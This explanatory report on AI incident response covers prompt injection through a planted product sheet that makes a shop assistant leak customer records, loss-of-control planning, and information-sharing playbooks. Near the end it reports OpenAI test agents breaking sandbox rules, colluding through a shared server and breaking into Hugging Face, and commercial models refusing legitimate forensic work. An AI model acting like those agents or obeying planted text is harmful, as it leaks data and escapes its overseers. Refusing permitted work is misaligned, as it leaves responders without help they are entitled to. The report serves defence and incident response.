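When engineers delete a bad document, they also have to remove its text from the assistant's search index and rebuild the index from clean material. Retrieval software usually cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The assistant searches an index of these embeddings, so it can keep reading passages from a deleted document if they remain in the index.

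Bad training data is harder to undo because it has already shaped the model's weights. The developer has to restore a version from before the bad data arrived, or retrain from data it trusts. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Rolling back is much faster, provided the developer kept the earlier version, but it brings back any weaknesses the newer version had fixed.

A company that rents its model may not have that option. *On-Call for AI Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that when the provider's update caused the trouble, the customer often has nothing to roll back, because it deployed nothing. A contract that lets the company stay on a named version for some months would help. Otherwise the company can repair only the parts it controls.

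### Why there is often no patch

Programmers fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty code and releasing a patch, which protects anyone who installs it. When a model follows instructions planted in a document, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can block the wording that worked, and a developer can train the model to resist similar wording, but a new version of the attack could still work.

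If a filter catches 90% of hostile messages and an attacker tries 20 wordings, at least one gets through about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), assuming each has the same independent chance. In their 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and four other agencies expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" many common risks.

Repair therefore has to reduce what a deceived model can do. If the database returns only the record of the customer whose message the assistant is answering, a planted document can't make the assistant retrieve forty addresses, however it is worded. The database has to enforce this limit, because an attacker could override a limit written in the assistant's instructions.

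The agencies recommend that developers give reading and acting to separate agents, prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and set up rules that automatically cut permissions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Their general principle, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, is to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Such restrictions do reduce efficiency. For example, an assistant that can see only one record can't help a woman who is asking about her mother's parcel.

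Some incidents that begin with a prompt have an ordinary fix. If a planted document came in through an upload form that should have required a login, programmers can permanently fix the form. This closes one route for attackers, but the model remains just as easy to deceive.

### Checks before restart

Before a system goes back into service, the Coalition for Secure AI wants the team to try to reproduce the attack, have testers attack the repaired system in other ways, and get leadership's approval at key stages.

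A few reruns of the attack without a leak prove little, but 300 in a row give roughly 95% confidence that the assistant leaks in fewer than 1% of runs with that document and wording. Testers should also reword the attack and include plenty of ordinary questions, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass any security test without being useful.

The coalition recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring than usual. The Isle of Man centre likewise advises turning features back on gradually under stronger controls. For an agent, this could mean letting it read first, then draft, and only later act.

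### A planted document, from first alert to restart

Suppose a stranger did plant a document in the mail-order company's files. All the times and counts below are invented.

At 3:05 on Monday morning, the rule that detects replies drawing on more than one customer's record raises an alert. The reply, which contains forty records, has already been sent. By 3:12 the engineer has removed the assistant's e-mail tool. The assistant can still write drafts, and at 2,000 messages a day, about 500 drafts will be waiting when the clerks arrive at nine. The engineer also disconnects the document store, since it may contain the cause, and copies the logs and the assistant's memory before changing anything else.

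The log for that conversation lists six retrieved documents. One is a product sheet that arrived by e-mail on Saturday and contains text addressed to the assistant. The engineer removes it from the index and keeps a copy. A search by sender finds a second sheet with slightly different wording, which a search for identical copies would have missed. Eleven conversations had used one sheet or the other. Only one leaked anything, but the assistant had saved notes from four of the eleven, and the engineer deletes those notes too.

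The steps in the coalition's playbook for poisoned retrieval data are to quarantine the item, have people review it, rebuild the index and log the incident. The company follows them on Monday afternoon and reconnects the clean store, but the playbook includes no test and no change to what the assistant may do. The coalition's separate playbook for prompt injection has a similar gap. It calls for suspending the session if the attack came from a user, but only for filtering or re-ranking the documents if the attack came from a retrieved document, so an assistant that has already read the text keeps running.

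So the company adds its own repairs. The database now returns only the message sender's own record, and a clerk must approve any outside document before it enters the store. On Tuesday the engineer puts the planted sheet into a test copy that can't send real e-mail, and runs it 300 times. The model is as easily misled as it was on Saturday, and the assistant still requests other customers' records in 20 runs, but the database blocks every request.

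The assistant fails on six of 200 ordinary questions, all from customers who wrote from an address the company didn't have on file. The head of customer service decides that clerks can take such questions and approves the restart. From Wednesday the assistant drafts replies for clerks to send. On Friday it answers one message in ten by itself, and the following Monday it answers all of them. Whenever a lookup is refused, that conversation goes back to the clerks.

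### When people have to take over

The shop could manage with drafts for two days, but a hospital or an electricity grid can tolerate less disruption. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quote, calls for planning that minimizes the impact on critical services if AI systems fail.

The simplest fallback is older software. The tianpan.co post on kill switches suggests replacing a conversational answer with keyword search or a fixed page of common questions, which leaves users with a "dumber" feature that still works. Other work needs people, and there may be too few of them. If a shop usually gets 2,000 messages a day and has five clerks who can each answer 100, they can handle only a quarter of the messages, and the plan must specify which ones. At a hospital, someone with clinical training should make that choice in advance.

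*SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a grid operator's assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and network notes. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment. The review calls for safe fallback procedures and "bounded deployment", meaning narrow permissions, isolation, a way to roll back and human approval.

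Switching off an assistant that relied on a corrupted manual would not be enough if the operators then used the same manual. Working without the assistant requires a separate, trusted copy of the procedures, stored where corruption in the assistant's sources can't reach it. It also requires people who still know the work, so staff should do some of it by hand from time to time.

### Building the response into the agent

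People are slow compared with an agent, so some researchers have tried to have the agent respond to its own incidents. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that runs inside an agent's working loop. A developer writes short rules, each specifying the tool that triggers it, a condition in plain English, and a remedy. One rule applies whenever the agent runs code. If a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, the remedy is to delete it and look for other copies.

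After each step, the agent checks the rules for the tool it has just used. If a rule's condition holds, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule for checking future plans, so that the software can block similar actions.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and an agent that uses a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. These are the totals across their risk categories:

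| | Coding | Household | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that caused an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Incidents remedied | 122 of 122 that allowed it | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Effective new rule written | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |

Detection took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and the remedy took another 11 to 26 seconds. On safe tasks, the checks made the household and browser agents about 40% slower. When GPT-5 wrote the original rules in place of the developers, the detection rate fell to 85% for coding and 89% for the browser, and some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

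Xiao and colleagues counted no remedy for 445 of the 567 coding incidents, nearly four in five, because the harm was irreversible. AIR acts after a step, so it can detect that an agent has posted a private file online but can't take the file back. The mail-order company likewise couldn't take back a sent e-mail. For harm of that kind, AIR helps by preventing a second incident.

The tests also gave the system some advantages. The developers wrote the rules from the test sets' own lists of risks, so they knew in advance which risks would appear. The tests included no rival system for comparison. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of those 35, and the coding agent was not tested on safe tasks. Even with no false alarms in 50 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, which would mean 120 abandoned replies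 a day at the shop.

A larger worry is that the agent judges itself. Xiao and colleagues accept that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person or a second check. Their experiments don't include an attacker who writes text to mislead both the agent and the check. Until somebody tests that, AIR looks most useful against accidents and familiar mistakes, with the database limit still in place as a backup.

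### When the operator has lost control

All of this assumes that somebody can still stop the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) is a planning framework for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Its main distinction, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, is between cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and cases where it would be impossible.

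Costly cases call for a response plan. Responders first contain the system by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks or power, then remove the threat, and only then lift the containment. For impossible cases, Gruetzemacher sees no point in a response plan. Instead, infrastructure has to be made harder to take over beforehand, so that an impossible case becomes a costly one.

Gruetzemacher then splits the costly cases by cause. In an accidental case, systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and the remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic cut-off that people can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In an adversarial case, an AI system is working against human control. Officials then authorise increasingly severe measures, and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Three classes describe how much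 the response may disrupt:

| Class | Reach of the containment |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on computing, networks or robots |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power |

Circuit-breakers suit the lower classes. Gruetzemacher thinks them generally wrong for class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

The scheme is an untested proposal, and its lower boundary is unclear. Class 0 includes events that a developer can stop easily and alone, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that starts at "extremely costly". Responders may also be unable to tell an accident from an adversary's action in the first hours, much as the clerk couldn't tell an attack from a malfunction, and the two call for opposite approaches to a quick reset. Gruetzemacher partly allows for this uncertainty by advising that,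 after a circuit-breaker has tripped, systems be restarted in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and kept there until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

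## How are collaborative cybersecurity playbooks structured?

A collaborative playbook sets out how separate organisations warn each other about an attack that may affect more than one of them. It covers what to put in the warning, who may read it and what the recipient does next. For example, the mail-order company's own incident is over once it has removed the planted product sheet and restarted its assistant, but the stranger may have sent the same sheet to many other shops, whose assistants could be reading it now.

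A rough calculation shows how much sharing helps. Suppose each of the fifty shops has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of noticing the sheet in any given week, independently of the others. A shop on its own would take ten weeks on average to notice it. With fifty shops, there is a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9^50) that at least one notices in the first week, so if they all share what they find, the rest could have a warning within days. If only five share, the chance that at least one of those five notices in the first week is 41%.

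### Two exercises and a draft

The JCDC playbook is the main American attempt to organise this kind of sharing for AI. CISA works with companies and other governments through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). In 2024 the JCDC ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents, one hosted by Microsoft and the other by Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and testing. About 150 specialists from AI companies, banks and the agencies of three countries took part.

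CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the organisers wanted to see how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, what information government and industry could usefully share, and where both sides' plans needed work. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the playbook. CISA has also posted the scenario from the first exercise, which other organisations can use in their own exercises.

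The finished playbook came out in January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as a guide to voluntary information sharing for AI providers, developers and adopters. CISA wrote the playbook mainly for the collaborative's partners, but intended its categories of information to suit other critical infrastructure operators too.

An exercise can test whether people understand a form and know whom to call, but not whether sharing information stops attacks. The praise in CISA's launch announcement is even weaker evidence because it came from companies that took part in the work, several of which sell AI security products.

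### Who may read the warning

Before the shop sends anything, it has to decide how far the information may travel. The playbook uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains for this purpose. The sender picks the label:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
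| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

An overly strict label can keep a warning from people who need it. If the shop marks its warning RED, the person who reads it at the provider can't forward it to the colleague who would install a filter. AMBER lets the provider use the details and warn other customers who need them. The shop might send a short description marked GREEN, which any retailer can read, and put the text of the planted sheet in a separate file marked AMBER. If both were in one document with a single label, the whole document would have to be AMBER.

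The labels are a convention among people who trust each other. They don't encrypt anything, and the worst penalty for ignoring one is usually being left out the next time information is shared.

The playbook also includes a checklist of restrictions that the sender can complete, because a colour doesn't cover them all. For example, the shop may be content for other retailers and foreign agencies to read its warning but not want to be named in it. It's better to settle this before the warning goes out.

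### What goes into a report

The playbook lists categories of information that partners can share before an incident, such as malicious activity, trends, and research that a company is about to publish. Advance notice of research is especially useful because it gives a provider time to reduce the damage before others learn of a weakness.

The playbook has a nine-row checklist for an actual incident or vulnerability. In a 2025 opinion piece for CyberScoop, *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, Sam Kinch says the checklist runs from initial detection to technical analysis and counts it among the playbook's best features. Kinch advises clients of the security company Tanium and used to direct the technical security team at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

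The playbook includes a completed checklist for a real case involving MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer maths questions. In January 2023 a researcher used prompt injection to run code on the site's server and gained access to the secret key the site used to pay for GPT-3. Anyone with that key could have used up the owner's budget. The site's operators replaced the key and began filtering some prompts. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had already published the case.

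Some entries on the completed checklist are marked "unknown". This is useful in an official example because companies tend to hold back a report until they can answer everything. Some questions about a case like MathGPT may never be answered. For example, a researcher who finds a way in can describe it exactly, but can't tell whether someone else found it earlier and used the key without being noticed.

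An early report from the mail-order company would have gaps too. The headings here are an illustration and not CISA's wording:

| Question | Answer at 9 a.m. on Monday |
|---|---|
| What happened? | An AI assistant e-mailed customers' records to a stranger |
| When, and how did staff find out? | 3:05 a.m.; a rule flagged the reply |
| Which system? | Customer-service assistant, with the provider's name and the model version |
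| How did the attacker reach it? | Text in a product sheet that arrived by e-mail on Saturday |
| Whom does it affect? | At least 40 customers |
| What has the company done? | Removed the e-mail tool, disconnected the document store |
| Who did it? | Unknown |
| Has it happened elsewhere? | Unknown |

The last line is the best reason to send the report at nine instead of on Friday, because CISA or the provider might know the answer within the hour.

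Responders to ordinary break-ins share indicators of compromise, traces such as a hostile internet address or the hash of a malicious file, which other companies can block automatically. In a prompt-level attack, the most useful trace is often the text itself, and sharing it gives others a working attack. If the shop shares only a description, it avoids that risk, but other companies can't build a filter from it. The MathGPT checklist includes the prompts, which is easier to justify for an old and public case than for an attack that still works. The text of a live attack should go under a restrictive label to people who can act on it, starting with the provider.

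The shop also has to remove personal data from the report. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this, along with linking the traces to a description of the attack and responsibly disclosing weaknesses in a model to its provider. The coalition acknowledges that privacy rules can discourage sharing, because anonymising a report takes extra work. Here that work is small, because others can recognise the product sheet without the forty addresses.

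### What CISA does with a report

The playbook divides CISA's handling into three steps: aggregate and validate, analyse and enrich, and defensive action.

First, the agency combines a report with other reports and checks it. One shop's account of a strange product sheet could be a mistake or a hoax, but four similar accounts from unconnected shops are hard to dismiss.

Next, analysts add information the shops couldn't know. They might find that the sender's address appeared in an earlier fraud, or that all four shops bought their assistant from the same supplier.

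CISA could then take defensive action, such as warning retailers, contacting other victims or asking the supplier to change how its assistant treats incoming attachments. In the launch announcement, CISA promises only to explain what it "may" do with a report. A shop that sends one has no guarantee of an answer, so it shouldn't delay its own repairs while it waits.

For more serious cases, the playbook calls for enhanced coordination, in which agencies and companies work on the problem together instead of passing reports from one to the next. Kinch welcomes this because state and local governments and private companies often meet sophisticated attacks before federal agencies do. A weakness that let strangers take over AI assistants at hundreds of hospitals would probably qualify for enhanced coordination, but a planted product sheet would be unlikely to.

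### The law behind the sharing

A company's lawyer may well advise against sending any of this. A competitor could obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request, or a regulator could use it against the company. Discussing common problems with rivals could also raise questions under competition law.

The JCDC playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address such worries. People often call the act "CISA 2015", but a different law created the agency CISA. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the act shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, adds that the government doesn't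 have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act. Sharing a document also doesn't waive legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's dealings with its lawyer confidential. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the act includes safeguards on how regulators use the information and allows companies to monitor for threats and take defensive measures.

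These protections cover only the sharing of information, so a customer could still sue the company for leaking the forty records. They apply only to qualifying information, and the company must first remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. If the assistant had fetched the records by mistake, with no attacker involved, a cautious lawyer would want to check whether a warning about the mistake qualified, since Congress wrote the act with cyber threats in mind.

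The act was still in force in early December 2026, but only just. Congress gave it a ten-year life and has since kept it going in short stretches:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expired |
| Late 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal to 30 September |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending measure moved the date to 11 December |
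| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced a spending bill with another extension |

Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) gives the February dates, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) gives the move to 11 December. Matishak reported on 8 December, in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026), that the act would lapse that Friday unless Congress passed legislation.

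Hardly anyone in the debate opposes the protections themselves. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal unless it also forbids the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has two bills that would extend the act through fiscal 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved a similar one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to include a renewal to 2035 in the annual defence bill. The prospects look better for 2027. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters' bills, to take over the committee from Paul when the Democrats gain control.

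It is harder to tell how much the uncertainty has affected sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that without the act's explicit permissions, exchanges between private companies might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change". He suspects the uncertainty has mainly deterred organisations that had not yet started sharing. But the act has been in force for most of the time since it first expired, and companies may have expected each gap to be short, so Daniel's experience doesn't show what would happen if the act ended permanently.

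Daniel also thinks the act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Daniel therefore favours a medium-length renewal of the present text, to give Congress time to rewrite it for AI. That seems sensible, provided Congress does rewrite it. A shop that wants to share on 12 December needs to check whether the act is still in force before it considers the definitions.

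### Playbooks that software can run

Organisations that receive a warning learn what has happened, but each must still work out how to respond. The sender could save them time by also sharing its procedure in a form that their own software could carry out. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a standard from OASIS, is designed for this purpose. Version 2.0 dates from 27 November 2023. The OASIS committee behind it explains on its page, *Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) for Cyber Security TC*, that organisations had no standard way to write down and exchange playbooks.

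A CACAO playbook is a structured text file. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* divides it into six parts: general details such as name and author, the workflow, definitions of who or what carries out the steps and which systems they act on, any extensions, labels such as those from the Traffic Light Protocol, and digital signatures.

The Coalition for Secure AI, which is itself an OASIS project, lists eight types of playbook. The examples are from the mail-order company:

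| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop an expected threat | Hold outside documents until a clerk approves them |
| Detection | Look for a known threat | Search the document store for the planted sheet |
| Investigation | Gather evidence | List every conversation that used the sheet |
| Mitigation | Reduce the harm without fully solving the problem | Remove the assistant's e-mail tool |
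| Remediation | Return systems to normal | Rebuild the search index and restart |
| Notification | Tell people | Warn the forty customers |
| Attack | Simulate an attack | Run the sheet against a test copy |
| Engagement | Deceive an attacker or gather intelligence | Add an invented customer and raise an alert if anyone looks up the record |

The workflow is a chain of steps, and the coalition lists eight types of these as well:

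| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| start, end | Open and close the workflow |
| action | Carry out commands, which may be instructions for a person |
| playbook-action | Run another playbook |
| parallel | Run several steps at once |
| if | Choose between two paths |
| switch | Choose among several paths |
| while | Repeat as long as a condition holds |

Every playbook needs at least a start, an action and an end. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, the documentation for a tool that runs CACAO files, explains that each step specifies the next one, and that an author can set different next steps for success and failure. For example, if cancelling the database key fails at night, the software should phone the engineer rather than continue as though the key had been cancelled.

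Some of the scores are easy to misread. The highest *severity* is 100, but the most urgent *priority* is 1. *Impact* is the disruption that running the playbook may cause, not the harm from whatever triggered it. A search that changes nothing could score 1, while a playbook that cuts laptops off from the network would score much higher.

The standard also covers what happens after a playbook is shared. Every version keeps the same identifier but carries a new modification time, so recipients can tell which is the latest. Only the creator may revoke a playbook, and revocation is permanent. A digital signature lets recipients check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Without one, an attacker who could edit the file in transit might make the recipients' own software switch off their defences. A signature doesn't show that the playbook's advice is good, so recipients should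 first test it on a copy of their system.

### A sample playbook for prompt injection

The coalition's framework includes six sample playbooks. The one for prompt injection starts with software that scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known hostile templates. Then comes a question: has the scan found an injection? If not, the playbook ends. If it has, a second question asks where the injection came from, and the answer decides the response:

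| Source of the injection | Response |
|---|---|
| A user's message | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompts |
| A retrieved document | Check retrieved documents more strictly, then rank them lower or remove content |
| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review |

On all three paths, the software then sends the details to the security operations centre and records the incident in a central log.

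The order is sensible because the first response starts without waiting for an analyst to read an alert. The split by source is also useful, because a hostile message affects one conversation, while hostile text in the configuration affects all of them and so justifies taking the whole agent offline.

In the mail-order case, if the scan recognised the text in the product sheet, the playbook would take the document path, which leaves the assistant running. If the scan missed it, the playbook would end without a record. A shop that adapts the sample should at least log the misses it learns about later, since otherwise nobody can tell how often the first question gets the wrong answer. The playbook also has no path for a step that fails, and its second question allows only one answer, although an attacker could both plant text in a document and send a message that refers to it.

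A person could follow the sample without difficulty, but software that expects CACAO could not run it as it stands. Comparing it with the standard and with the coalition's own lists turns up these differences:

| In the sample | In the standard or the coalition's lists |
|---|---|
| The playbook type is "incident-response" | The coalition's eight types don't include it |
| Both questions are steps of type "decision" | The coalition lists "if", "while" and "switch" |
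| It gives no version of the standard | The version is compulsory |
| The author is a team's name | The author must be an identifier |
| Times stop at the second | Times need three decimal places |
| The actions contain descriptions but no commands | An action carries out commands |

These problems aren't equally serious. OASIS writes that types "should" come from its list, which in a standard is a recommendation, so an unlisted type is allowed. It only makes the playbook harder to find when searching by type. The "decision" steps are a bigger problem, because a program that doesn't recognise a step can't determine which step to run next. They are simple to fix by making the first question an "if" and the second a "switch". Whoever makes the change should check the exact names in the standard, since the first is named "if-condition" in the COSSAS documentation. The missing commands would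 take the most work, because each company has to write them for its own systems.

Four of the other five samples have the same unlisted type and the same "decision" steps. The fifth, which looks for poisoned training data, follows the standard much more closely. It gives the version, uses a listed type and contains commands. But it has an impact score of 60, although it only scans a dataset and asks a person to review the results. The score probably reflects the harm that poisoning would do instead of the disruption from running the check. The playbook also breaks the standard by listing an activity, identifying indicators, that none of its steps carries out.

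The slips do little harm to a reader who wants ideas for a procedure. They matter more as a sign that AI incident response is far from automated sharing. Companies need to use the same words to exchange playbooks, and these slips occurred even though the coalition and the standard belong to the same organisation.

### A common vocabulary

MITRE ATLAS, the source of the MathGPT case, is meant to supply some of that shared vocabulary. It is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and a code for each technique. If organizations use the same codes in their incident reports, an analyst can find matching incidents with a search instead of reading every report.

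The coalition maps its case studies to ATLAS but uses technique codes inconsistently. In one case study, AT1081 means hijacking an agent's goal through persistent prompts, but in the next it means a feedback-loop attack. AT1080 appears under three names. Neither code follows ATLAS's own format, in which technique codes begin with "AML.T". A company should therefore take codes directly from ATLAS and describe each technique in a sentence of plain English, so that readers can still identify it if the code is wrong.

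Since October 2024, MITRE has also run a scheme through which organisations can submit AI incidents and receive anonymised data about other members' incidents. This suits companies that want to warn others without being named.

The companies that build the most capable models have a channel of their own in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its slides for NIST's May workshop list three kinds of information that members share:

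- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses:** flaws that somebody could exploit, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- **Threats:** attempts to reach or manipulate a model without permission, including the methods and traces involved.
- **Capabilities of concern:** things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or advanced hacking.

The JCDC playbook covers attacks and weaknesses but has no equivalent of the last category. If a developer discovers that its new model can plan a biological attack, that isn't an incident in the playbook's sense, but other developers with similar models would want to know.

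The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and its slides warn against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting duties. The worry is reasonable, because a regulator might later count the reporting deadline from the day a provider mentioned a half-formed suspicion to its competitors. Lawyers who fear this will tell engineers to say less. But the warning also suits the companies, which would rather talk to each other than to a regulator. A serious incident shouldn't stay within the forum just because members learned of it there.

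### What has become of the playbook

CISA called the JCDC playbook a "living document" at its launch, and Jen Easterly, then its director, promised regular updates. Nearly two years later, there is no public sign of a second edition. An update could cover the greater freedom companies now give agents and the control incidents of summer 2026, both of which came after the exercises.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for revising the playbooks that CISA writes for federal agencies' own incidents and vulnerabilities. The revised playbooks would take account of AI systems and require agencies' heads of information security to consult their heads of AI. The plan asked NIST to work with industry to include AI in response teams' standards, frameworks and equipment, and encouraged agencies to share information about AI vulnerabilities. NIST has made visible progress with its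 May workshop and the October practices. CISA does not seem to have published a revised edition of its federal playbooks.

CISA's position has weakened in the meantime. Daniel told Roll Call that, because of reduced staff and funding, CISA was issuing fewer alerts and NIST was adding context to only some of the software vulnerabilities it catalogues. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, published on 2 November, that CISA is missing from public discussions of President Trump's new AI task force. Experts warn that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. CISA already has relationships with these operators, which a new body would need a long time to build.

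CISA is still active in the field. It helped write the October practices, and its 30 November alert drew on incidents it had handled itself. But aggregating, validating and enriching reports takes analysts, and an agency with fewer of them will do less of this work or take longer.

### Why companies hold back

In 2025, Kinch's main complaint was already that information sharing was too slow. Kinch writes that when companies or state and local governments send DHS information about a threat, it has often taken weeks or months to reach other federal agencies such as the FBI. The article gives no figures or cases to support this, and Kinch's employer, Tanium, sells security software. But Kinch has worked at both DHS and the military's Cyber Command, which receive such information.

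If the delay is typical, it removes much of the benefit of sharing. In the example of the fifty shops, each had a 10% chance a week of noticing the planted sheet. After six weeks, 47% would have found it on their own (1 − 0.9^6). A warning then would be new to only about half of the shops, and some of those would already have lost data.

Kinch's broader criticism is that voluntary sharing depends on trust, and that companies and the government have long been wary of each other. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, many companies worried that reporting an incident to federal agencies would lead to regulatory action or expose their data. Because the playbook is voluntary, these companies can choose not to report incidents.

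The usual reply is that the law and the playbook already address part of the problem. The 2015 act limits a company's risk in sharing information, and the company can ask CISA to pass on its warning without naming it. Kinch agrees that legal protection is valuable, and says that trust requires, among other things, rigorous use of that protection, secure channels, and clear rules for handling shared intelligence.

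That reply addresses the fear of lawsuits reasonably well, but other fears less well. Legal protection reassures people only if they expect it to last, and in 2026 a company's lawyer had to look up the act's expiry date before answering. An unattributed warning may still identify its source if it includes details such as a mail-order firm, forty records and a Monday in November. Readers also can't question an anonymous source unless CISA passes messages between them. Neither legal protection nor anonymity speeds up reporting.

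A shop's quickest useful warning is therefore often to its own provider, which can check that morning whether other customers have the same product sheet, if its contracts allow it. The shop can also report to CISA at the same time, and that report reaches shops that use other providers.

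## How well have organisations responded in practice?

The best-documented response to an AI incident so far followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried it out in July 2026, while the company was testing their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, so OpenAI was dealing with a control incident, while to Hugging Face it looked like a cybersecurity incident with an unknown attacker. Both companies have published accounts, so readers can compare their responses.

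### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several signs that came before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

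The server failed under the agents' activity on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials, steps close to those the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. By 6 July they had rebuilt the server and reported a flaw in its software to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

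After an ordinary break-in, fixing the vulnerability usually keeps the intruder out, but here the company restarted the test with the source of the problem still inside it. The agents had the same kind of tasks as before, some of them impossible, and they looked for another workaround. Under the federal key practices, which followed in October, operators should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume.

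Information also failed to reach leaders. Staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that its existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detection and response on 5 and 6 July. A written escalation threshold, such as "any contact between agents that should be isolated", would have given the on-call staff a reason to report it.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

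The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed active there until Monday. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents also reached five customer datasets.

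Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July, five days after AI agents broke into its systems. The company had found the intrusion earlier that week using software in which a language model sorts security alerts. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. They also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. When the company published the disclosure, it could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

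To reconstruct the attack, responders had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the evidence looked like an attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Anthropic's models. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The SANS self-check includes a question about this problem, and a team that had never run such a model would have lost time setting one up.

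Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

It is harder to tell who stopped the attack. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity. But METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack then wound down. Hugging Face's containment may therefore have ended an attack that was already fading.

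### From alert to shutdown

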